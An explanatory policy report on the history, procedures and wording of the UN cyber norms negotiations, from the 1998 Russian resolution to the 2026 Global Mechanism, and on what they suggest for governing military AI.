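# UN cyber norms as a precedent for governing military AI

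## What the UN cyber talks are and why military AI diplomats look to them

The UN cyber talks are negotiations about how states should behave towards one another in cyberspace. They began in 1998 with a Russian draft resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Eight temporary bodies followed, and then a permanent one, the Global Mechanism, which opened in March 2026. Governments have agreed on eleven voluntary norms, accepted that international law applies to their conduct in cyberspace, set up a directory of emergency contacts and promised help to states that lack the skills to defend themselves. In official texts, diplomats write "information and communications technologies", or ICTs, instead of "cyber".

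The First Committee now also negotiates resolutions on military uses of artificial intelligence. Some of the people working on these resolutions see the cyber talks as a model, while others see them as a warning.

### Norms, pledges and treaties

Most of what states have agreed about cyberspace is not legally binding. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and the cyber norms are voluntary. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven, including one that a state should not harm the information systems of another state's emergency response teams, the specialists who restore networks after an attack. A state that breaks this norm may lose standing or invite retaliation, but it has not broken the law unless the act is illegal for other reasons.

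A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by particular governments that is not legally binding. In 2015 the United States and China each pledged not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit their own companies. *UN Norms*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the wording left both free to keep spying for national security.

A *treaty*, by contrast, is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection, following the 1969 Vienna Convention, defines it as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The UN's Cybercrime Convention is an example, and it too began as a Russian proposal. It deals with crime, and states negotiated it outside the First Committee.

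The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* defines *consensus*, in its most basic sense, as the adoption of a text without a vote; if 192 states agree and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. The General Assembly adopted Russia's 1998 resolution this way. In the cyber groups, the rule effectively gives every participant a veto. There is a reason to accept this, since a state that votes against a text with no legal force has little reason to carry it out.

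A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk that one state will misread another. The clearest example is the contact directory, which went live on 9 May 2024. Governments name diplomats and technical officials their counterparts can reach during a cyber incident, and the UN Secretariat sends these contacts a test "ping" every six months. States endorsed this arrangement in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025).

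### Spying, disruption and armed attack

The state cyber operations that concern these talks are acts by government agencies, or by hackers working for them, against someone else's computers or networks. The intruders usually get in through a software flaw or a stolen password, secure lasting access, and then use it for their intended purpose. Some operations involve no break-in and instead flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. RUSI estimates that perhaps fifty countries have some offensive cyber capability.

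In espionage, the intruder copies information and leaves the system working. States do this to each other all the time, and neither custom nor law forbids it outright, which is one reason negotiators have kept it out of the UN talks.

Disruption means interfering with the system itself by deleting data, locking users out or shutting down a service. The 2007 attacks on Estonia, for example, knocked government, bank and newspaper websites offline. *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, credits those attacks and the cyber side of the 2008 Russia–Georgia conflict with reviving a stalled UN process. In their 2025 United Nations report, states noted that disruption falling well short of force may still violate another state's sovereignty or the rule against intervening in its affairs.

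Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers an "armed attack" has a right to defend itself, by force if necessary. A cyber operation that opened the gates of a dam and drowned the people below would be a strong candidate. But states have not agreed on whether a cyber operation can qualify, according to Digital Watch's online guide to the negotiations, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Most known operations fall below that threshold, in what Paul Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss NGO ICT4Peace, calls a "grey zone".

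These categories are hard for the victim to tell apart. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes placing malware in an adversary's power grids, transport controls and water systems as a widespread practice. An engineer who finds foreign code in a grid's control software knows that somebody got in, but may not be able to tell from the code whether the intruder wanted to study the grid or to switch it off one day, since the same access serves both purposes. Much of the diplomacy concerns the period between discovering an intrusion and responding to it.

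### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia's interest in the subject was partly strategic. MP-IDSA traces the 1998 draft to unease about American dominance in information and military technology after the 1991 Gulf War. RUSI argues that Moscow wanted a binding agreement to constrain the United States in a field where Russia was far behind. The resolution that passed was much milder. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999) invited member states to send in their views, including on whether developing international principles was advisable at all.

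The talks then took place in two kinds of temporary body. Each Group of Governmental Experts (a cyber GGE) had 15 to 25 experts, nominated by their governments, who met behind closed doors. Each Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) was open to every UN member state. Both worked by consensus. UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, covers the first five expert groups. The sixth and the two working groups came later.

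| Years | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | General Assembly resolution 53/70 | Information security joins the UN agenda |
| 2004–2005 | First cyber GGE, 15 members | No consensus, no substantive report |
| 2009–2010 | Second cyber GGE, 15 members | Short report calling for dialogue on norms, confidence-building and capacity-building |
| 2012–2013 | Third cyber GGE, 15 members | Agreement that international law applies |
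| 2014–2015 | Fourth cyber GGE, 20 members | The eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth cyber GGE, 25 members | No consensus, no substantive report |
| 2019–2021 | First OEWG, all member states | Consensus report that endorses the earlier results |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth cyber GGE, 25 members | Guidance on what each norm asks of states |
| 2021–2025 | Second OEWG, all member states | Contact directory; agreement on a permanent forum |
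| 2026– | Global Mechanism, all member states | First chair elected in March; first substantive session in July |

The norms came seventeen years after the first resolution, and RUSI regards the 2015 agreement as the high point of the process. Later work mostly confirmed the agreement, explained it or brought more states into the talks.

The Global Mechanism has no end date. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session each year and a review conference in the fifth. It also has two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building, which will first meet on 7–11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes the consensus agreement to create such a body as an achievement at a time when multilateral processes have more often collapsed. It also says the new forum inherits the old disagreements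 and the old veto. States that want a treaty and states that think the existing texts are enough are no closer to agreement than before.

### The framework for responsible state behaviour

Diplomats call the sum of these agreements the framework for responsible state behaviour. Each successful group reaffirmed the earlier reports and added to them, and the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) describes the framework as "cumulative and evolving". Its main parts are settled, but building it up across several reports has made it harder to follow. Digital Watch notes that states still have no clear common understanding of everything it contains.

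- Norms tell governments what others expect of them and give everyone a common standard for judging conduct.
- International law supplies the binding duties, among them the Charter's ban on the use of force and the duty to settle disputes peacefully.
- Confidence-building measures reduce the chance that a government mistakes an accident, or a crime, for a hostile act by another state.
- Capacity-building gives states the people, skills and institutions to detect and handle an attack, to apply the norms and to take part in the talks.

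States also discuss threats, from ransomware to the sabotage of undersea cables, to build a shared understanding of what the other four parts are meant to address. Some accounts list the regular talks as a further part.

The parts depend on each other. A norm that asks a government not to knowingly let others launch attacks from its territory has little effect if that government cannot detect them, and a contact directory is of little use to a ministry that has nobody to list in it. The 2015 experts acknowledged that developing countries might be unable to carry out some of the measures until they had acquired the capacity.

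Norms add detail to international law without forbidding anything it allows or replacing any legal duty. For example, the UN Charter doesn't mention emergency response teams or software supply chains, but a norm can name them without states having to renegotiate the Charter or settle how an old rule applies to a new case.

### Why the comparison with military AI

The UN's phrase "AI in the military domain" covers a wide range of systems. The most mundane include software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox or plans supply routes. Decision-support systems are closer to the fighting. They sift drone footage, intercepted messages and other data, and recommend something to a human officer, such as a route or a list of targets. Autonomous weapons are at the far end of the range. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action.

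States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The body that holds these talks is also called a Group of Governmental Experts, but it is unrelated to the cyber groups. A series of summits on military AI more broadly, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began outside the UN in 2023.

The case for looking to cyber starts with a shared feature: both technologies are largely software, and the classic methods of arms control suit software badly. Cold War negotiators could cap the number of tanks, limit where they were stationed and require notice before large numbers of them moved. The cyber experts of 2010 and 2013 drew on those agreements when they wrote about confidence-building. But RUSI observes that the 2025 cyber report includes none of these measures, because it is hard to see how they would apply to something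 intangible. RUSI also judges outside inspection technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

Military AI poses much the same difficulty. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look identical to one that does not. The difference is in their code, which an update can change after an inspection.

Both are also dual-use, meaning that civilians and soldiers use the same technology. The General Assembly recalled this in the opening lines of its 1998 resolution. A program that sorts holiday photographs relies on methods that can also identify vehicles from the air, so a ban on possessing the technology would affect hospitals and car makers as well as armies. The cyber negotiators avoided this problem by writing norms about conduct instead of possession. These norms cover what a state should refrain from doing with its capabilities and what it should do when another state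 asks for help. This is probably the most transferable idea from the cyber talks, but it is also the one that makes compliance hardest to check, because conduct in both fields is often secret.

Much of cyberspace is privately owned, and companies build many of the most capable AI systems, so in both cases governments are negotiating over things they do not fully control. Both technologies also change quickly. The 2015 norms do not address cloud computing or artificial intelligence, a gap that RUSI would like states to close. Voluntary texts avoid the slow process of ratification, but the cyber norms still took seventeen years, and military AI is likely to change over a period that long.

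The politics may carry over too. If Russia sought binding limits in 1998 because it was behind, states that are behind in military AI have a similar reason to seek them now, and the leading states have reason to prefer voluntary ones.

Diplomats also look to the cyber talks partly out of institutional habit. The same UN committee handles both subjects, and the cyber texts already cover AI to some extent, since states recorded in 2025 that large language models had made malicious cyber activity easier to carry out. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records the election of Egriselda López of El Salvador as the mechanism's first chair. She also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although that forum deals only with civilian AI.

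None of this shows that the cyber talks are worth copying, which depends on whether they changed what states do and whether the same methods would work for military AI. Meyer welcomes the new forum but writes that states have frequently breached the norms. Even a clear answer to the first question would not settle the second. The norms may have restrained states for reasons specific to networks, such as the risk that an attack on shared infrastructure will rebound on the attacker. Or they may have failed because networks make it easy to hide who was responsible, in which case a similar norm might work better for a weapon that a state's own troops use in the open.

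## How the negotiating groups worked and what they left out

The procedure of the UN groups explains much of what the cyber norms cover and what they never mention.

### From mandate to endorsement

Each group began as a draft resolution in the First Committee, where states negotiate such drafts every autumn. The resolution set the group's size, subjects and deadline, and the full General Assembly adopted it. For an expert group, the UN allotted seats to governments, which nominated the experts, mostly diplomats who took instructions from home. The five permanent members of the Security Council always had seats, as Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) notes. The UN spread the rest across regions.

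The experts elected a chair, met for about four separate weeks, and worked through drafts that the chair revised between meetings. Andrey Krutskikh of Russia chaired the first two groups. Deborah Stokes of Australia, Carlos Perez of Brazil, Karsten Geier of Germany and Guilherme Patriota of Brazil chaired the next four. The groups published no minutes. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Turning down the heat on cyber norms* points out that the format allowed only a consensus report or no report at all. If a group agreed on most of a text but not all of it, the public would not learn which parts it had settled.

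When a group agreed on a report, it went to the Secretary-General, who passed it to the General Assembly. The Assembly's endorsement extended the report's reach beyond the governments in the group. Twenty governments wrote the 2015 report, for example, and the Assembly then called on every UN member to be guided by it.

An open-ended working group has no appointed members, and the UN broadcasts its formal meetings online. Jürg Lauber of Switzerland chaired the first group and Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the second. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, counted 3,210 statements and 198 working papers across the second group's eleven sessions.

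### One failure, then three agreements

James Lewis, who wrote the RUSI analysis and served as rapporteur to the groups of 2010, 2013 and 2015, blames American opposition for the first group's failure in 2005. HCSS (2021), a Dutch think tank, blames disagreement among the permanent members of the Security Council over the direction of the report, and adds that few other governments took much interest. The disagreement was partly about scope. Russia wanted to treat information itself, including news and propaganda that cross borders, as a possible security threat. The United States wanted to discuss only networks and attacks on them, because it saw the Russian position as an argument for censorship.

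By the time the second group reported in 2010, the 2007 attacks on Estonia had made governments take the subject more seriously. HCSS describes awareness among senior officials before the attacks as low. The United States, which had cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution in 2005, co-sponsored it in 2010. The group also limited its request to a programme of work, to which the South African expert insisted on adding capacity-building. The next two groups filled in that programme in stages.

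The groups agreed while they wrote broad principles and got into trouble as they moved towards particular legal rules, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet. This explains their record better than the friendlier international climate that another Cipher Brief article credits for the early successes. The climate helps explain the agreements of 2010 and 2013, but hardly the one in 2015, when the experts agreed on eleven norms a year after Russia had annexed Crimea. In 2017 the fifth group broke up over how international law applies, even though its chair held the talks open past the last scheduled round and circulated one more draft. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, also blamed the format, which had come under strain as the membership grew.

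### Two rival groups, then one

In autumn 2018, the First Committee considered two competing drafts. Russia's, which became resolution 73/27, created a working group open to every member state. The American draft, which became resolution 73/266, created a sixth expert group, with 25 members. Russia said its plan would end the practice of negotiating in a small, closed group. Western governments objected that the Russian text reworded the norms, and they suspected Russia of trying to reopen the 2015 agreement.

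The Assembly adopted both texts that December, the Russian one by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12, so at least 64 governments must have voted for both.

Having two groups did less harm than many diplomats had feared. The working group reached consensus in March 2021 and the expert group on 28 May. Their memberships overlapped and their results were compatible. All UN members had now endorsed the earlier reports in a negotiation open to all of them. ICT4Peace's *Incremental Progress Or Circular Motion* (2021) was less positive about the expert group's report and described such progress as more circular than linear.

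The two tracks had already begun to merge. In December 2020, before either group had finished, the Assembly adopted resolution 75/240, which set up a second working group to run until 2025. A year later Russia and the United States co-sponsored a resolution that welcomed both 2021 reports and backed the new group. Nobody convened a seventh expert group. France and Egypt had meanwhile proposed a standing "programme of action" devoted to practical work, and for several years there was a risk that it would become a rival track. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, believes the thematic groups of today's Global Mechanism fulfil that idea.

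### What a small group can do that a large one cannot

Small groups worked faster than large ones. The fourth expert group wrote the eleven norms in about a year, while the second working group needed five years to produce a contact directory, eight confidence-building measures and the design of its successor. Small groups also discussed issues in more depth, since experts in a closed room can explain a red line or try out wording without committing their governments. In open plenaries, delegations tend to read out prepared positions. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes broad agendas and long-winded statements that left little room for technical detail.

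The large groups had a stronger claim to speak for everyone. Until 2021, a government with no seat in 2015 could fairly say that others had written the norms. The major powers had dominated the earlier process, but the Stimson Center counts developing countries among the most active participants in the second working group.

Any member could block a text, yet two of the six expert groups, with up to 25 members each, failed to agree on one, while both working groups, open to all 193 UN member states, succeeded. Two working groups are too few to prove much. But the permanent members of the Security Council sat in both kinds of group, so the number of likely objectors grew less than the membership did. The working groups also settled for less. Lewis argues that broad participation works against meaningful agreement, and the texts give him some support, since the most substantial one came from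 a group of twenty.

### The last week of the second working group

Delegations met in New York on 7–11 July 2025 to negotiate the final report. Without it, they would have had no agreed successor to the working group, and the permanent forum they had been designing for years might not have been created. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* follows the text through a first draft, two revisions and the final version, and describes a shared determination to avoid failure.

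Gafoor got there mainly by removing whatever one camp or the other could not accept.

| Subject | In the drafts | In the final report | Among the objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | "Exclusively" peaceful purposes | Peaceful purposes, and use consistent with international law | United States, Italy, Brazil |
| Use of force | A test based on an operation's scale and effects | No test | Russia, Cuba, Iran |
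| Civilians in war | Reference to a 2024 Red Cross conference resolution | No reference | Russia |
| Critical infrastructure | A list of sectors | No list, more on cross-border infrastructure | Russia |
| Norms | Adoption of a voluntary checklist | Further discussion of the checklist | Russia, Iran |
| Thematic groups | Three, one of them on international law | Two, neither on international law alone | United States, EU, Australia |
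| Capacity-building fund | Steps to set it up | No decision | United States |

Russia and its partners were responsible for many of these cuts, but not all. The African Group, Egypt, Brazil and Colombia wanted a separate group on international law. The United States opposed it because some states had said openly that they would use it to push for a treaty. Egypt replied, correctly, that the group could not have imposed a treaty because any recommendation would need consensus, but this did not change the outcome.

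Some compromises left out text that each side wanted. According to the Stimson Center, the chair balanced the removal of passages on humanitarian law against the removal of references to a proposed treaty. Other compromises combined competing wording. France wanted the new body's name to mention "responsible State behaviour", while Russia and Iran wanted the older language about security. The name now contains elements of both, so almost everyone shortens it to "Global Mechanism".

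Observers disagree about whether the final version kept one of the most important passages, the earlier consensus language reaffirming that international law applies. The Stimson Center and Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) both report that it dropped this language. Digital Watch, which goes through the section point by point, finds that states did reaffirm that international law applies, naming the UN Charter and its ban on the use of force. Most likely, the basic statement survived in a reduced form, without the surrounding detail.

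Delegations reached agreement by eleven o'clock on the last morning, unusually early for these talks. Global Partners Digital, a British rights organisation, suspects that they were tired and had settled for the least that everyone could accept. It also criticises Western governments for not fighting harder over the law.

### Spying and attack, the missing subjects

In Lewis's view, the three main problems in cyber security are crime, espionage and warfare, and the groups confronted none of them. Another part of the UN handled crime. Negotiators routinely left out espionage and discussed offensive operations only in general terms. No major power was willing to give up such operations, so leaving them aside made agreement possible but limited what it could achieve. Russia and China resisted direct references to the laws of war, arguing that these would legitimise fighting in cyberspace. Lewis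 adds that some Western governments were quietly content with the impasse because it preserved their own freedom of action.

In the July 2025 talks, the United States raised the planting of malware in critical infrastructure for later use, perhaps the most dangerous routine practice in the field. States could not agree to mention it, so the final report does not. Lewis would like a norm against the practice in peacetime, but he sees no room for any new UN norm in the current political climate.

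Excluding espionage may have been necessary for agreement, but it was not enough, since negotiators also excluded it in 2005 and 2017 and those groups failed. The exclusions were also incomplete. The norm protecting emergency response teams rules out one kind of offensive operation, even though it leaves most others alone. In 2025 states also kept ransomware and commercial spyware in the text, over the objections of Russia and others who wanted criminal matters dealt with elsewhere.

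The Stimson Center defends the process, arguing that the UN is the only place where governments with such different views deal with one another on cyber security. It also notes that more than 35 states have published their reading of how international law applies to cyber operations, which the talks encouraged them to do. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July 2026 plenary that states had regularly reached consensus on cyber security despite the poor wider security climate, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Her office services the talks, so she is not a neutral judge, but the series of agreed reports since 2021 supports her claim.

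Both sides can be right because they measure different things. The defenders show that the talks changed what governments say to each other and how many take part. Their best evidence is probably the published legal positions, in which governments address questions that the consensus texts avoid. But none of this evidence meets Lewis's test, because it doesn't show a major power giving up an operation it wanted to conduct.

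### Who else may enter the room

The early expert groups did not want to deal with the companies that own and defend much of cyberspace. Lewis recalls a 2013 dinner at the German mission to the UN, where a large American technology company hosted the negotiators and invited them to speak. None of them spoke, and the dinner ended soon afterwards.

Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) had a right to attend the working groups. Any state could bar other organisations without giving a reason.

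States fought over this rule again in July 2025. Russia, China, Iran, and the African and Arab groups wanted to keep it. Chile and Canada coordinated a counter-proposal with the support of 42 states. Under their plan an objecting government would have had to give detailed written reasons, the UN would have published them, and a majority vote could have settled the matter in the end. Gafoor's compromise, as UNODA sets it out, goes as follows:

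- The objecting state tells the chair, and gives its general reasons only if it wishes.
- The chair passes on what it learns and consults informally for up to three months.
- The forum may then admit the organisation, but only by consensus.

Since the objecting state is part of that consensus, it keeps the last word.

The first test came in the spring of 2026. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 92 organisations applied and that states blocked 50 of them, with Russia alone objecting to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar disclose that their own organisations were among the 50. The *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026) gives different numbers, 43 blocked out of 70, and lists the EU's own security institute among those blocked. By either count, states blocked more than half. The new chair, Egriselda López, approached the eight objecting states before the July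 plenary, but none changed its position.

Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the ban hurts poorer governments most. Rich governments can consult their own companies and researchers, whereas a small foreign ministry may depend on the experts it meets at the UN. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that in July other states replied that the agreed rules permit objections and that objections help to keep politics out of the discussion. A more practical defence is that admitting companies and campaigners might also harm the talks, since Lewis believes that China and Russia will not negotiate seriously with them present. But the same rules ask states to use objections "judiciously", which is hard to reconcile with one government making 43, mostly without giving reasons.

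Blocked organisations can still submit papers and hold side events. More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which argues that the objections do not apply to the informal thematic groups. Iran maintains that the same restrictions apply there.

The access rules end by stating that they "shall in no way create a precedent for any other UN process". A government that wants the same veto in talks on military AI will therefore have to argue for it again, although it could propose identical wording.

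### The first year of the Global Mechanism

In the permanent forum, only the plenary can make decisions, and it does so by consensus. The two thematic groups are informal. They hear from specialists and can only make recommendations. The chair changes every two years. The first review conference, in 2030, can change how the forum works but not whether it continues.

Delegates to the temporary groups spent a lot of effort arguing over what would replace them. Now that the forum is permanent, they no longer need to. But EU Cyber Direct points out that the temporary groups' deadlines also pushed delegates to agree, as happened in July 2025. A review four years away may not put the same pressure on them.

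At the organisational session of 30–31 March 2026, Russia began by contesting how López had been nominated. Iran and Russia then complained that one item on the draft agenda did not properly reflect paragraph 9 of the founding text. The EU and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would reopen the deal.

The harder dispute was over who would run the thematic groups. López proposed appointing two co-facilitators for each, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Russia, Iran, China and others wanted the members to approve the names by consensus. Russia also argued that an even split favoured developed states, which make up less than a fifth of the UN's membership. Egypt and Senegal backed López, arguing that delay would hurt the developing countries most eager to start work. The session ended without settling either question.

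Both disputes were settled by July. The plenary adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 on its first morning without objection. The contested item now refers "in particular" to paragraph 9, alongside another annex, so Iran and Russia got their citation and the West kept the five-part structure. López went ahead and named the co-facilitators herself, choosing Australia and Egypt for the group on specific challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela protested that members should have elected them or approved them by consensus, but the appointments stood. A chair can evidently use her discretion to get around a veto on organisational matters, at least when most delegations support her.

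On substance, states returned to their old positions. Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026). On the last day, Russia accused Italy of politicising the meeting by raising attacks on Ukraine, and Ukraine responded. López closed by asking for flexibility. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing session, she told delegates that consensus would remain the rule but could not become "an endless negotiation over every word" of a first proposal.

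By early December 2026 the thematic groups had not met. One will discuss emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss the basic capacities states need to protect it. In mid-November López circulated questions to guide both discussions. At the close of the July session she was still consulting states on how the groups' conclusions would reach the 2027 plenary, where one state's objection can block any of them.

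## The eleven voluntary norms and how they were drafted

The eleven norms take up little more than a page of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). The experts offered them as recommendations "for consideration by States", and each one uses the word "should". Diplomats refer to them by the letters in the table.

| Kind | Norm | In plain words |
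|---|---|---|
| Restraint | (c) | Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for cyber acts that break international law |
| Restraint | (f) | Do not unlawfully and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or otherwise impair its service to the public, or knowingly support such acts |
| Restraint | (k) | Do not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use such teams for malicious activity abroad |
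| Positive duty | (a) | Cooperate on measures that make cyberspace more stable and that prevent harmful practices |
| Positive duty | (b) | After an incident, consider all relevant information, including the context, the consequences and the difficulty of establishing who was responsible |
| Positive duty | (d) | Consider how best to exchange information, help one another and prosecute terrorists and criminals |
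| Positive duty | (e) | Respect the UN's resolutions on human rights and privacy online |
| Positive duty | (g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure |
| Positive duty | (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks from your territory |
| Positive duty | (i) | Take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain of digital products trustworthy, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
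| Positive duty | (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share information about fixes |

All eleven norms are voluntary, so they are duties only in a loose sense. Three are restraints, but the one on territory mostly calls for action, because states usually break it by doing nothing about an attack. Only the other two directly limit what a state's own operators may do to another country's networks.

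### How the list came together

The expert group of 2012–2013 had discussed norms and international law as a single subject. The next group separated them, as Andraz Kastelic recounts in Dominioni and Persi Paoli's edited volume. Its members could then set out what they expected of one another without first settling what the law already required, which probably helped them agree on so many norms in a year. But the agenda item on norms kept the word "rules" in its title, and states have argued about binding rules under that heading ever since.

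The United States wanted both of the norms that limit a state's own operations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, it also got the norm it wanted on requests for assistance. The two limits do not restrict lawful wartime operations, which served the interests of a country with large offensive capabilities.

Russia and China had less success in adding to the list. They and four Central Asian states had proposed an international code of conduct for information security, but the experts merely "noted" it. They were more successful in keeping out humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which are basic principles of the laws of war. Lewis recalls in his RUSI analysis that they objected to any mention of these principles among the norms. The experts put the four words in their chapter on international law instead, without saying where they came from.

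### What the infrastructure norm permits

The norm on critical infrastructure is the broadest restraint on the list, and each of its qualifiers takes something away.

"Should not" marks the norm as voluntary, and diplomats watch such verbs closely. When Kastelic listed the new norms that states had proposed, he meant to leave out anything phrased as a legal obligation, such as "States must".

"Conduct or knowingly support" covers operations by a state's own agencies and by outside hackers whom the state helps while knowing what they are doing. A government that merely tolerates a hacking gang has not supported it, although the norm on the use of a state's territory may apply. A government that pays a contractor but avoids asking about the targets can deny that it knew. The experts never defined how much help counts as support.

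The phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law" creates the largest exception, because it means the norm discourages only what is already illegal. In wartime, the law allows an attack on a power station that supplies the enemy's forces if the station is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, so the norm does not discourage such an attack. In peacetime, states disagree about which disruptive operations are unlawful, and a government that considers its operation lawful can conclude that the norm does not apply. Deleting the phrase might not have changed much, since the experts also wrote that none of the eleven norms limits action "otherwise consistent with international law".

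The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, such as when code that a state aimed at one company spreads to a hospital. But the adverb appears before "damages" and not before "otherwise impairs", so a state might arguably break the norm by unintentionally disrupting a public service. The 2021 experts repeated the wording without resolving this ambiguity.

The verbs also limit what the norm covers. Read literally, it does not cover copying the plans of a power grid, because that neither damages nor impairs the grid. It also does not cover hiding malware in the grid's controls, at least until somebody activates it.

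States have no agreed list of critical infrastructure. The 2021 United Nations report leaves each government to decide what is critical on its own territory, and gives examples from hospitals and water supply to elections. A government can designate as much infrastructure as it likes, and an attacker may not know what it has designated.

That leaves cases such as an intelligence agency deliberately blacking out a foreign city in peacetime. Few governments would defend such an act in public, and the norm gives other governments agreed wording to cite against a state that commits one.

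### Response teams and territory

The norm on emergency response teams has fewer gaps. It has no clause about international law and omits the word "intentionally", although an accident would hardly count as an "activity to harm" a team. It protects only "authorized" teams, so a private security firm that restores networks after an attack may fall outside it. It also protects the teams' systems only against harm, so a spy who reads a team's email can argue that the norm does not forbid it.

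In return for the protection of its computer emergency response teams, a state should not use them for malicious activity abroad. Army medics are similarly protected under the laws of war, but lose that protection if they join the fighting. The 2021 UN expert group suggested that governments publicly declare that they will not use their response teams for malicious activity. Like the other norms, this one does not limit action that is consistent with international law, so a state at war could still claim an exception.

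The norm on territory depends on the word "knowingly". The 2021 experts wrote that nobody expects a government to monitor all cyber activity within its borders. It should act once it becomes aware of a wrongful act that comes from or passes through its territory, or once another state notifies it in good faith, but it need only take reasonable steps within its capacity. A government can therefore avoid much of this responsibility by not looking for wrongful acts, until someone notifies it of one.

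The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" narrows the norm further. Strictly speaking, only states, or people whose conduct the law attributes to a state, can commit such acts, so the norm may not cover crimes by an extortion gang working for its own profit. The 2021 experts made this less clear by writing that a state should not let non-state actors commit wrongful acts from its territory either. The norm on requests for help covers some of these cases, since it applies to malicious activity against critical infrastructure whoever is behind it.

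### Guidance instead of amendments

States have never changed the wording of the eleven norms, but they have added explanations of them. In 2021, the sixth expert group wrote about nine pages of guidance, norm by norm, and called it an "additional layer of understanding". The General Assembly welcomed the result by consensus.

Some of the guidance is practical. Under the norm on territory, the affected state should notify the state from which the attack seems to come. That state should acknowledge receipt, which does not mean it accepts the accusation, and then make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. If it lacks the skills, it can ask other governments or companies for help, and they should not use the opportunity to hack it. For the norm on infrastructure, the experts encouraged governments to adopt laws requiring review and oversight of their own operations against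 foreign infrastructure. For the norm on supply chains, they suggested independent certification of products and a ban on hidden functions.

This method worked partly because it required little of governments. The guidance often uses "could" and "may consider", and no government had to accept a new expectation in principle. But only 25 governments wrote it, and some of those not involved have criticized it for that.

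The next step was a checklist. In 2023, states asked Burhan Gafoor, who chaired the second working group, to draft one. His *Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions* appeared as an annex to the group's 2024 progress report, published by the United Nations. It mostly turns the 2021 guidance into boxes that a ministry can tick. Among its suggestions are these:

- decide which sectors of the economy count as critical infrastructure
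- set up crisis communication networks and test them
- give legal protection to researchers who look for software flaws
- classify emergency response teams as critical infrastructure

Of the 65 boxes on the checklist, 14 concern protecting a state's own critical infrastructure and three concern the norm against attacking other states' critical infrastructure. One of those three is for deciding which of the state's own sectors are critical.

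Lewis considers the checklist a low baseline and cites one of its requirements, acknowledging receipt of a message, as an example. That criticism is fair if the purpose is to restrain the major cyber powers. But Gafoor presented the checklist as a capacity-building tool, and a ministry starting from very little may need a low baseline. Côte d'Ivoire, which set up its national cyber security agency in October 2024, told the working group that the checklist was valuable for identifying needs and priorities. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024), a record of the group's session that December, also reports that the United Kingdom called it "the right level of detail".

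Iran, however, objected that the checklist drew on the 2021 experts' report, which it said not everyone had accepted. Cuba made a similar complaint about the earlier expert groups. Kastelic reports that Egypt, Russia and the United States also had reservations. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), states agreed only to keep discussing and updating the checklist in the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization".

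The same report shows how a new concern can enter the framework without becoming a new norm. The United Kingdom had asked for the checklist to include text on commercial hacking tools, with a reference to human rights. States did not add it, but the final report contains similar language under the norm on supply chains, without the reference to human rights. There, states proposed steps to ensure that the sale and use of such tools are consistent with international law.

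### Why there are still eleven

States formally agree that the list can grow. The experts wrote in 2015 that states could develop additional norms over time, and later groups repeated the point. The second working group's mandate made developing the norms a priority and allowed the group to change them. In February 2024, Gafoor invited governments to consider specific additions. Delegations made more than 800 statements on norms in five years, but none of the proposals won consensus.

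Kastelic's list of these proposals is not exhaustive, but about four-fifths of its entries come from Russia, Iran or China. Many reflect complaints about the United States and its allies. Russia wanted a norm against unsubstantiated accusations followed by sanctions. Iran wanted one against using advances in digital technology for economic or political coercion. China wanted suppliers to promise not to install backdoors. Proposals like Russia's and Iran's had little chance of adoption under a consensus rule because they would have restricted tools that Western governments use.

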